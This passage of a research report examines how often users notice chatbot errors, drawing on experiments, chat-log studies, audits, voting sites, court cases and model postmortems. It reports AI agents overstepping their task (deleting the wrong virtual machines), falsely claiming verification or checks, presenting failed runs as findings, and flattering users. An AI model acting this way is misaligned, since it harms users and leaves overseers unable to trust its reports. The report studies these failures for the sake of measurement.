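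In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's scores for teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, which is evidence about how the size of errors affects detection, not their frequency. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied the number of errors people saw, from one to five, but it measured how much they then bid to use the AI, not how many errors they caught.

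*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* describes experiments in which people compared faces with help from an AI. In some conditions, mismatched faces were rare. People performed much worse when the AI was wrong. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it.

### From images to text

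A chatbot's answer stays on the screen, as a mammogram does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such images with older vigilance experiments, in which the signal soon disappeared. The screening results are therefore the better guide to how people read a chatbot's answer. A reader can also go back to a sentence, just as people in the correction experiment could reverse an answer. But rereading may not reveal a wrong year to a student who doesn't know the right one, while the people in that experiment already knew what a hammer looked like.

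Reading also has a different purpose from searching. A radiologist looks for cancer, whereas the student wants to learn about the canal and may not be looking for errors at all. If so, the student has less vigilance to lose as errors become rarer, and the share of errors caught could fall less than in the image experiments, even though the student misses more of them.

Readers may also misjudge how rare errors are. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* explains that expectations about how common targets are affect search differently when they come from experience than when they come from instructions. A chatbot user's experience of errors consists only of those they think they have caught. In the signal detection example, the reader flags about 1.6% of the new model's answers, rightly or wrongly. If the reader took that for the true error rate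 and raised their threshold to match, they would catch 14% of errors instead of 28%, although the model had not changed.

A reader who knew the audited rate of 4% would have no reason to raise the threshold again. The trial of warnings for physicians cannot show whether a general figure like this would help on its own, because the physicians who saw one also saw a rating for each case.

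## What records of deployed chatbots show

Most people in these experiments knew they were supposed to judge answers or find targets. Ordinary chatbot users are asking their own questions, and nobody has told them to look for mistakes. Records of their conversations therefore give a more realistic picture of how people react when a chatbot fails, but they can't show whether a user noticed an error without mentioning it.

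### A hundred thousand ChatGPT conversations

WildChat is a public collection of just over a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, when it ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Users got free access in exchange for the release of their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof took the English conversations, removed those that were adversarial, explicit, impossible to classify or immediately refused by the chatbot, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

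Checking one of these conversations can take a lot of research, because users ask for help with complex code or assume a deep knowledge of pop culture. The two researchers therefore each reviewed 100 conversations, defined eight types of failure, and had language models do the labelling. At first, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read each conversation and decided directly whether it contained a failure and whether the user had reacted. The models disagreed too often, so the researchers split the task into two stages.

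In the first stage, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 go through a conversation turn by turn and attach tags from a list of 63. Fifty tags describe the chatbot's behaviour, such as "factual error" or "silent assumption", and 13 describe the user's, such as correcting the chatbot or expressing frustration. In the second stage, the labelling model reads a short report of the tags, which shows where the three models agreed, but not the conversation itself. It then chooses one of four labels: no failure, a visible failure (the user reacted), an invisible failure (the user did not), or a mixture of both kinds.

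Potts and Sudhof compared three versions of this procedure on 10,000 conversations. They treated each of the four labels as a separate yes-or-no question, so two models that chose different labels still counted as agreeing on the two that neither chose. The last column, calculated from their figures for each label, shows how often both models chose the same label.

| What the labelling model read | Agreement per label | Same label for the conversation |
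|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 86% | about 72% |
| Conversation and tags | 91% | about 82% |
| Tags only | 94% | about 88% |

The researchers chose the tags-only version and say its two labelling models disagreed on 6% of cases. But the models disagreed on about 12% of conversations.

Two models that read the same short report will usually reach the same verdict even if the tags in it are wrong, so high agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. Agreement was much lower in the first stage, where a model has to decide whether an answer was false. The models matched on the "factual error" tag 85% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 71%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for that tag and 0.20 for silent assumptions. It was higher for whether a user had corrected the chatbot (0.70), so the labels are probably more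 reliable about users' reactions than about the chatbot's failures.

Potts and Sudhof argue that the labelling models can reliably detect failures because they are far more capable than the models that wrote the answers. That is plausible for answers from 2023. But they did not score the labels against human reference answers, so the labelling models' detection rate is unknown.

Opus 4.6 labelled the full set and found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations.

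| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

According to Potts and Sudhof, a company that looked only for overt signs of trouble would catch 12% of the failures. But users also reacted in the mixed conversations, so the company could find 21% of the failed conversations by looking for those signs. If silence always meant that the user had noticed nothing, failed conversations would outnumber those in which users noticed a failure by 4.7 to 1.

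The 63% failure rate also includes competent answers to questions the user didn't ask, which the researchers call "the silent mismatch", so it is not an error rate. If the student asked how the Suez Canal was built and got an accurate account of the 1956 Suez crisis, the conversation would count as a failure without containing a false claim. The silent mismatch, the walkaway and the confidence trap were the three most common types, and each appeared in more conversations than the 7,632 with visible failures.

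### What silence can mean

Much of the silence comes from conversations in which the user sent only one message, which make up 63% of the total. A user can react to an answer only by writing another message, so any failure in those conversations is invisible, whatever the user thought of it. In conversations with at least two user messages, the invisible share of failures drops from 79% to 50%.

Most of the invisible failures appear to come from single-message conversations, although Potts and Sudhof take the 50% as evidence against this. In their figures, users reacted in 13,189 of the failed conversations, all of which must have had a second message. If those are half of the failures in longer conversations, the other half is another 13,189, and the remaining 36,179 invisible failures, or 73% of the total, come from single-message conversations.

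The 50% is the better figure to use, but it may overstate the share of failures that users missed, because the labelling model's instructions define an invisible failure as one the user "did not catch" or did not react to. A student who sees that 1969 must be wrong and closes the window counts the same as a student who copies 1867 into an essay. If half of the silent users in longer conversations had noticed the failure, users would have noticed something wrong in 75% of the failed conversations, and the correction factor would be 1.3 instead of 2.

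The mixed conversations are better evidence that users miss failures, because these users had shown they were willing to complain. Of the 13,189 conversations in which the user reacted to a failure, 42% contained another that the user did not react to. Some of these users may have seen both problems and mentioned only the more annoying one. Agreement between the labelling models was also lower on which conversations were mixed (kappa 0.63) than on which failures were invisible (0.83).

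Users sometimes said nothing about a failure even when the conversation itself exposed it. For example, a user can see that a chatbot has given two different years for a canal's opening without knowing the correct one. Users who said nothing either overlooked the contradiction or decided it wasn't worth raising. Contradictions were rare, but they occurred together with confident false claims more often than chance would predict.

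Users' reactions also depended on the subject. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most over-represented in software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can easily check answers and tend to know enough to spot mistakes, which agrees with the experiments on experts. Silent mismatches were over-represented in creative writing, where a user who gets a decent poem in the wrong mood may accept it. These contrasts are weaker in plain proportions than in the study's main measure, which adjusts for how common each subject and type of failure is. Still, chatbot developers who rely on complaints to learn about failures will hear more about those in code than those in poems.

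### New models, old questions

WildChat's conversations are more than two years old, so Potts and Sudhof also drew 2,000 single-message conversations at random and collected new answers from four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. They labelled these answers with the same two-stage process. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

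The invisible share in this test does not measure what users notice. The people who had asked the questions never saw the new answers, so they could not object to them, and an answer dating the canal to 1969 would be as invisible as one dating it to 1867. The researchers sensibly limited the test to one message because they did not trust simulated users to react as real ones would. The test therefore cannot show whether people notice a smaller share of a newer model's failures.

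The fall in the failure rate is more informative, although its size is uncertain. The calculation above implies that about 57% of the single-message conversations in the full set failed. A random sample of 2,000 should have had a rate close to that, and 41.7% is much too low to be due to chance. Either the sample was unusual or the labelling gave different results the second time.

The labelling models also lost their advantage, because Opus 4.6 was now judging its own answers and those of models about as capable as itself. Suppose it caught 90% of the old models' failures but only half of the new models'. A measured fall from 41.7% to 10% would then mean a true fall from 46% to 20%. The new models would still be much better, but they would fail more than two-fifths as often as the old ones, rather than about a quarter as often, as the measured rates imply.

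The tags from the first stage give some idea of which problems disappeared. The table compares the original answers with Sonnet 4.6's answers to the same 2,000 questions.

| Tag | Original answers | Sonnet 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted off topic | 74 | 0 | −100% |
| Conversation stalled | 167 | 8 | −95% |
| Went ahead without clarifying the request | 790 | 434 | −45% |
| Made a silent assumption | 316 | 199 | −37% |
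| Delivered more than the user wanted | 344 | 558 | +62% |
| AI malfunction | 30 | 69 | +130% |

Most readers would notice an answer that wanders off topic, but an assumption that the chatbot never mentions is much harder to see. The conspicuous problems almost vanished, while the unstated assumptions fell by just over a third. This change in the mix lowers the detection rate in the selection formula, and it is the closest the WildChat work comes to evidence for the trend.

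This is weak evidence, though. The models that applied the tags barely agreed with one another about silent assumptions or about when a chatbot should have asked for clarification. Malfunctions, which ought to be easy to notice, more than doubled. Rising user expectations, which Potts and Sudhof suggest as a possible cause, can't explain that increase because the questions were the same ones from 2023 and 2024. Factual errors are missing from the published list, which covers only the five tags that fell most and the five that fell least or rose. They presumably fell by between 45% and 95%, so it is unclear which group they resembled more.

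### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations allow a more direct comparison between errors users noticed and errors in general. They check whether a new model's answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on these conversations but repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. We would expect this if improvements remove noticed errors first. Suppose the older model makes some error in 60 of 100 flagged conversations and repeats the flagged error in 30, while the newer model makes some error in 55 and repeats the flagged one in 15. Users who remember the old mistakes will find half of them gone, even though the share of answers with an error has fallen by only a twelfth.

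The same pattern can appear without any improvement, because a chatbot's answers vary. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for the canal in one conversation out of ten, and a student flags it. If the same model answers the question again, the flagged error will be gone nine times out of ten. This is an example of **regression to the mean**, in which cases chosen for an extreme result tend to look more ordinary when measured again. Because the test conversations were chosen for their flagged errors and not for any others, the share of answers with any error falls less than the share with the flagged one.

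A fair comparison therefore has to rerun the older model too, so that chance affects both models. OpenAI says the figures for older models in its card come from recent snapshots of those models, which suggests that it did this. But the comparison would still be distorted if many of the flags came from users of GPT-5.5, because each model has its own weak spots and these users would have flagged those of GPT-5.5. A different model with the same overall accuracy would repeat fewer of those errors and make others that nobody has had a chance to flag.

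Suppose two models each tend to get 100 out of 2,000 questions wrong, and 50 of those questions are the same for both. Users of the first model flag its errors on all 100 of its questions. If the second model then answers those 100 questions, it will get only 50 wrong and will seem to make half as many errors, although the two models are equally accurate. OpenAI could check for this effect by reversing the test, collecting errors that users flagged in Sol's answers and measuring how often GPT-5.5 makes them. If GPT-5.5 also repeated few of Sol's errors, the July result would reflect differences between the models more than progress.

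Later results give the selection argument less support. In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol on flagged conversations and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest when the models had very little time to reason. Noticed errors may still have disappeared faster, but the large fall in both measures shows that other errors became less common too. As noted earlier, OpenAI's August figures showed that errors had fallen by about as much on flagged conversations as on ordinary fact-heavy questions.

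How much a model seems to have improved on flagged conversations depends heavily on which older model it is compared with. In July, Sol made "slightly fewer" errors on these conversations than GPT-5.5. In August, an updated version of Sol had an error rate roughly 60% lower than that of a different model, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI published the August comparison when it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, with Sol and the smaller Luna.

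OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, again includes the test on cases flagged by users.

In July, OpenAI described these conversations as especially prone to errors and not representative of normal traffic. In September, it added that error rates on them should be much higher than the true rates in ordinary use. These conversations also can't be used to calculate how often users notice errors, because that requires knowing how many conversations users read without flagging anything. A random sample of ordinary conversations, like the one in OpenAI's deployment simulation, does not depend on users complaining.

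### Answers that look finished

People may check a chatbot's output less when it looks complete. In February 2026, Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* examined 9,830 conversations with Claude for signs of careful use. In conversations where Claude produced an "artifact", such as a program, a document or an interactive tool, users gave more precise instructions, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

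The differences are small, and polish may not be the cause. People who ask for a program have different aims from people who ask about history, and they can test the program outside the chat, where Anthropic would not see it. But if polish does discourage checking, users will catch a smaller share of errors as models produce more finished work, even if the errors are no more subtle.

Two cases recorded at OpenAI show how differently users can learn of a failure. OpenAI automatically monitors its employees' work with coding agents, whether or not anyone complains. In one case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the agent could not find them, it picked three others, stopped the processes running on them and deleted working files. The agent stopped when the user objected.

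In the other case, the agent edited a research draft to say, falsely, that an equation had been computed and verified. Its script had inserted the known answer instead of calculating it, which the agent found only when someone challenged the claim. A reader of the draft would have seen the correct value and the word "verified", and no sign that the calculation hadn't been done. OpenAI selected these examples to illustrate misbehaviour, so they can't show how common either kind is.

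Newer models seem to make this second kind of error less often. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tasks that normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's rate was ten times Astra's. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims to have checked something the model had not checked, Sol's rate was four times Astra's.

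These tests were artificial, and OpenAI ran them without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage such reports. The results are still evidence against the idea that progress mainly removes conspicuous errors. Users have little chance of noticing that a plausible answer came without the search it needed, so if models made fewer of these errors and nothing else changed, users would catch a larger share of the errors that remained.

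### How often users object, and how often they are right

Estimates of how often users object vary widely with what counts as an objection. In WildChat, users reacted to a failure in 13% of all conversations. In the 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant described earlier, there was about one typed complaint for every 200 sessions. The two datasets differed in their users and chatbots as well as their definitions. Under the WildChat labeling instructions, a pointed request for clarification counts as a reaction, and so does asking the same question again.

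A broad definition captures more failures, but it also includes messages that have nothing to do with a false claim, such as a request repeated because the first answer was too long. A narrow definition, such as an explicit statement that a fact is wrong, is closer to what this report means by a reported error, but it leaves out the user who asks "are you sure?" after reading that the canal opened in 1867.

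These records give little evidence of whether users are right when they object. Potts and Sudhof tagged whether a user had corrected the chatbot and, separately, whether the chatbot had made a factual error, but not whether the correction was right. Suppose the chatbot correctly dates the canal to 1869 and the student insists on 1867. The labelling model in the second stage would receive the information that the user had corrected the chatbot, but not the dates. If it treated the correction as a sign of failure, the count of chatbot errors noticed by users would include the student's mistake.

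A chatbot can turn a user's mistaken objection into a real error by giving in. If it apologises and changes the correct year to 1867, the student leaves satisfied, and anyone who reads only the end of the conversation might record it as a successful correction.

False flags would affect OpenAI's test too. If a user flags a correct statement, it enters the collection as an error, and a better model may well repeat it because it is true. Unless OpenAI removes such cases, they would make the newer model look worse on the second measure, and the fall OpenAI reported in July would understate how much less often Sol repeated real errors.

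The best figure so far for how often people object to correct answers comes from the experiment in which 115 participants rejected accurate medical advice 14% of the time. This figure probably overstates how often users object to correct answers unprompted, because the participants had to give a verdict on every conversation, while a user with only mild doubts will usually say nothing. Users who do object are likely to be more confident, but they can still be wrong, for example when they firmly misremember a date.

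A company could measure the accuracy of its users' flags by having experts check a random sample of them. If the experts confirmed 70 of 100, the company would know that about 30% of its flags were false. It would still not know the detection rate, because the errors users missed are in answers nobody flagged. Suppose the service gives 100,000 answers and users flag 1,000, of which 700 are real errors. If 1% of the unflagged answers also contain an error, users have caught 700 of 1,690 errors, or 41%. If 5% do, users have caught 700 of 5,650, or 12%.

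## Surveys, public votes and incidents: users' impressions against later checks

Surveys can ask users about thoughts they never typed, which chat logs leave out. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,153 US adults about AI and news. *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% rarely. About half of these users said they at least sometimes came across news there that they thought was inaccurate.

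That October, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit of the same kind of answers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some problem in 81%.

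"About half" and 45% count different things, so their similarity doesn't show that users notice nearly everything the journalists notice. The exact Pew figure in the table comes from Barrett Media's *AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT Account for Less Than 10% of News Consumption*.

| Figure | Who judged | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | US adults who get news from chatbots | People who at least sometimes see news they think is inaccurate |
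| 45% | Journalists | Answers with a significant issue of any kind |
| 31% | Journalists | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
| 20% | Journalists | Answers with a significant accuracy issue |
| 14% | Journalists | Answers with a significant lack of context |

Pew's figure is a share of people, so it depends on how many answers each person reads. Suppose users notice an error in 2% of answers. Someone who has read five answers has about a 10% chance of having noticed at least one error, while someone who has read a hundred has about an 87% chance. The same rate of noticed errors could therefore produce very different survey results.

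Pew also asked about news that people thought was inaccurate, which includes accurate news they had misjudged. Many respondents had little confidence in their own judgement. A third said they found it difficult to tell what was true in chatbot news, and another 42% were not sure whether it was difficult.

The EBU's 45% isn't an error rate either, although Gizmodo's headline, *AI Assistants Get News Wrong 45% of the Time, Study Finds*, presents it as one. A correct answer with no source could count as having a significant issue. Gemini raised the total considerably, because 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue. The other three assistants averaged about 34% for significant issues of any kind. The 20% figure for accuracy is closest to the true error rate as defined here, though it leaves out small inaccuracies and covers only the questions the broadcasters chose.

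The choice of questions affected the results. Not counting sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was still changing, and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do.

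Even so, the audit found some errors that readers could catch more easily than others. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope a month after his death, when Leo XIV had already succeeded him. Most people who followed the news would have noticed. Copilot, asked about bird flu, wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. To catch that error, a reader would have had to open the article and check the date.

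### Age, trust and checking

Younger people report more errors. Media Confidential's *Pew Survey* (2025) reports that 59% of users under 30 said they at least sometimes saw inaccurate news, compared with 36% of those 65 and over, and interprets the difference as scepticism. But in BBC research cited by the EBU, almost half of UK adults under 35 said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, compared with just over a third of all adults. Heavier use could explain both results, since people who read more answers meet more errors and may also rely on the assistants more. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so this is only a guess.

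Surveys can also ask people whether they check AI output. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The 66% doesn't show how often people skip the check, and skipping it is reasonable for low-stakes tasks such as listing party games. The 56% can include only employees who found out about their mistakes. An employee who never checks, and whom nobody corrects, would honestly answer that AI had caused no mistakes.

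The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, by Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, asked people in six countries about AI answers in search results. Only about a third of those who had seen them said they always or often clicked through to the sources. Readers who don't click would miss the date on the Oxford article.

None of these surveys can test the trend by itself. The audit comes closer, because the BBC had graded answers in an earlier round. Among answers graded by the BBC alone, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, while refusals fell from 3% to 0.5% of questions. The assistants therefore improved while attempting more of the questions they might once have declined. Someone would have had to show both sets of answers to ordinary readers to learn whether users noticed a smaller share of the remaining issues. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue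 the audit on a rolling basis, and adding a panel of lay readers would cost little.

### Whether voters check facts

In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders of LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, tested how reliable its visitors' votes were. Graduate students voted again on 160 comparisons from each of two pairings of models, without seeing which model was which. They were told to check facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison.

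Visitors agreed with the individual students in 72% to 83% of cases, while the students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They considered the votes good enough to rank models, which is fair, because a ranking can still be accurate with many careless votes if the carelessness doesn't favour one model. The votes are less useful for counting errors, because a voter can miss a small error in the better answer and still agree with the student.

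Surge AI, a company that sells data labelled by experts, reached a much harsher verdict in *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company competes with public voting as a way of judging models and chose its own standard for a good answer, so someone independent needs to repeat the review. The founders' figure has the opposite problem and comes from 2023 models, whose mistakes were probably easier to see.

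Length and layout also affect votes. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the length of each answer and its use of headings, lists and bold text to the statistical model behind the rankings. Length had by far the largest effect. After this adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjustment may go too far, since some answers are longer because they contain more of what the visitor needed.

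A developer can exploit such preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, where it ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked around thirtieth. LMArena published a sample of the votes and said that style had been an important factor. The experimental version's answers in the sample were long, chatty and full of emojis.

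Citations offer a more direct test, because visitors can open them. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. Visitors preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims they were attached to. If visitors had routinely followed the links, answers with irrelevant citations should have received fewer votes. This is the best evidence that most voters don't check, and it is consistent with how the evaluators behaved in *Plausibility as Failure*.

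### Invented cases in court

Courts are a good place to catch errors, because each side has a lawyer with a reason to find fault with the other's work. In 2023, lawyers for the airline Avianca could not find several of the cases cited in an opponent's brief, because ChatGPT had made them up. The judge sanctioned the two lawyers responsible. Since then, courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to the researcher Damien Charlotin's database, cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most of these decisions involve people representing themselves.

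The records also include professionals. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

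Both accounts draw on the Guardian's reporting. For the wider count, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The search could find only cases where somebody noticed the problem and a judge then wrote about it in a published judgment. The 25 therefore exclude cases where a false citation went unchallenged or the parties settled before judgment.

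The 25 cases don't all concern factual errors, either. In one, a police officer had asked Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into the statement most likely to make a judge weep, and the judges objected to how the officer had prepared it.

Tallies can also include errors that no AI made. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a commercial tracker still listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents. The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI played no part, but a careful count would have listed the case separately.

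The tally could grow even while the error rate falls, because more people use AI to write court documents and, since 2023, judges and opposing lawyers have known to look for invented cases. To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many filings used AI and how many of those somebody checked.

A quick search can also show that a case is invented. Hicks describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that quietly harm the client. To catch a bad argument, a person has to know the law and think about the client's position, and a client without a lawyer may do neither.

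*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a correction fixed one kind of mistake and left another. The defendants reported fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he or a colleague had revised it with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. This removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Anyone can check a quotation by searching for its words in the judgment, but a reader has to study the judgment to find out that it doesn't support an unquoted claim. The defendants did so and wrote to the court again.

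People may not check their work carefully even after someone catches errors in it. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them.

### Invented references in accepted papers

Scientific reviewers have less reason to look up references than opposing lawyers do. They review without pay, often several papers at once, and a paper may cite fifty others. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported on its scan of 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The software flagged references it could not match to anything online. Staff checked these by hand and confirmed at least 100 invented references in 51 papers, about 1% of the papers scanned. Some of these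 references were entirely made up, while others combined a real title with the wrong authors or altered a real paper's details.

All of these papers had passed review, normally by three or more experts, and had been chosen over thousands of rejected submissions. The reviewers may have read the research itself closely. The conference's organisers pointed out that a faulty reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. They are right, but a reader might reasonably wonder what else the authors did not check.

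GPTZero's scan is closer to an audit than the court tallies are, because it covered every paper the company could obtain instead of relying on complaints. Its 1% is therefore a share of a known number of papers. But the company looked for only one kind of error, and it has a commercial interest in finding many. Its software would not flag a reference to a real paper that contradicts the claim it is cited for, just as a search for a quotation would not flag the corrected brief in Delaware.

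### Flattery that testers had half noticed

Users sometimes find a problem before the developer does. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI described what had gone wrong a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good before the release. The company had also given the new version to a small share of users, and their behaviour suggested they liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and decided to trust the figures over the testers.

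Over the weekend, users posted examples of the model's flattery on social media, including praise for obviously foolish plans. Late on Sunday, three days after the release began, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, and the process took about a day.

The two kinds of user feedback had conflicted. One change in the update added a training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI concluded that this had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. A person just told that their business idea is brilliant may well click thumbs up, while someone who reads the same exchange in a screenshot has no stake in the idea and can see the flattery immediately. The episode suggests that people judge an answer better when it isn't about them, though it also depended on the flattery being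 blatant enough to be worth posting.

### A month of faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three separate faults in the company's systems that made some of Claude's answers worse and took longer to discover. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two other faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code. The other sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the system's choices.

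On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply, after being hard to tell apart from the usual ones in early August, but Anthropic did not at first connect them with the change. It corrected the routing logic on 4 September, thirty days after the error began, and had deployed the fix widely by the middle of the month.

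Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, which would let it still finish a test problem. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, so they could not easily examine faulty answers that users had not submitted as feedback.

Users deserve credit for the discovery, but for more than three weeks, while the routing error affected fewer than one request in a hundred, nobody could pick it out from their complaints. It became apparent when that share rose twentyfold within days and other faults were producing stray Chinese characters. People compare a model with how it behaved last week, so they have no better week to compare it with if it has always made a certain kind of mistake in 1% of its answers.

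Developers need complaints as well as better tests, because users try things that no tester thought of. But complaints, like flagged conversations, don't show how many faulty answers people accepted.

### Work that its usual owners graded

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can also hide differences. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into an index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing a chart or running a small experiment, and its staff grade the results by hand against the standard they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average in the October round. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the number of tasks at 11.

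The two models were also close on the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable. So in October the index and the hand grading agreed. In November, Epoch tested their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They roughly tied on the index again, but in the hand grading Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither they nor the four other models met the employee standard.

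Astra left 35% of the requirements unmet and Fable 18%, though the two models have about the same index score. These aren't error rates, since a requirement can concern taste or clarity. The 17-point gap might also shrink or grow on other work, because there were so few tasks and they all came from one organisation. But the graders do this kind of work themselves, which makes them the sort of reader who catches subtle errors.

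In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who read only the write-up would have learned something false about those models, and would have had to inspect the settings to find out why. By contrast, Fable 5.1 drew a chart so crowded that anyone who looked at it could see the problem.

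Ethan Mollick's impression of Fable 5.2, which he used before its release, fits the claim that the gap can widen as models improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he writes that the model still falls well behind people at parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe. He is one experienced user and can report only the weaknesses he noticed.

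## What medicine, taxation and other fields found when they audited

Long before chatbots existed, hospitals, drug regulators and tax authorities compared reported problems with the results of systematic checks. The table gives five such comparisons, each with the correction factor that converts the smaller count to the larger one.

| Setting | Smaller count | Larger count | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
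| Three US hospitals, October 2004 | Staff reported 4 harmful events | Three methods together found 393 | 98 |
| US hospitals, Medicare patients, October 2008 | Incident reporting systems held 40 events | Record review found 293 | 7 |
| US hospitals, Medicare patients, October 2018 | Hospitals' tracking systems held 94 events | Record review found 266 | 2.8 |
| Side effects of medicines, median of 37 studies | 6% reached a reporting system | Intensive searches found 100% | 17 |
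| US individual income tax, 2014–2016 | Auditors' finds imply $145 billion a year | Estimated total, $278 billion a year | 1.9 |

None of these factors applies to chatbots. They are not strictly comparable with one another either, because the studies differed in what they counted.

### How hospitals look for unreported harm

Hospitals ask their staff to report incidents, usually on a form. Reading every patient's full record would uncover more, but it takes too long. In 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit organisation, developed a cheaper method called the Global Trigger Tool. A trigger is a clue in the record that medical care may have harmed the patient. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, describe the procedure:

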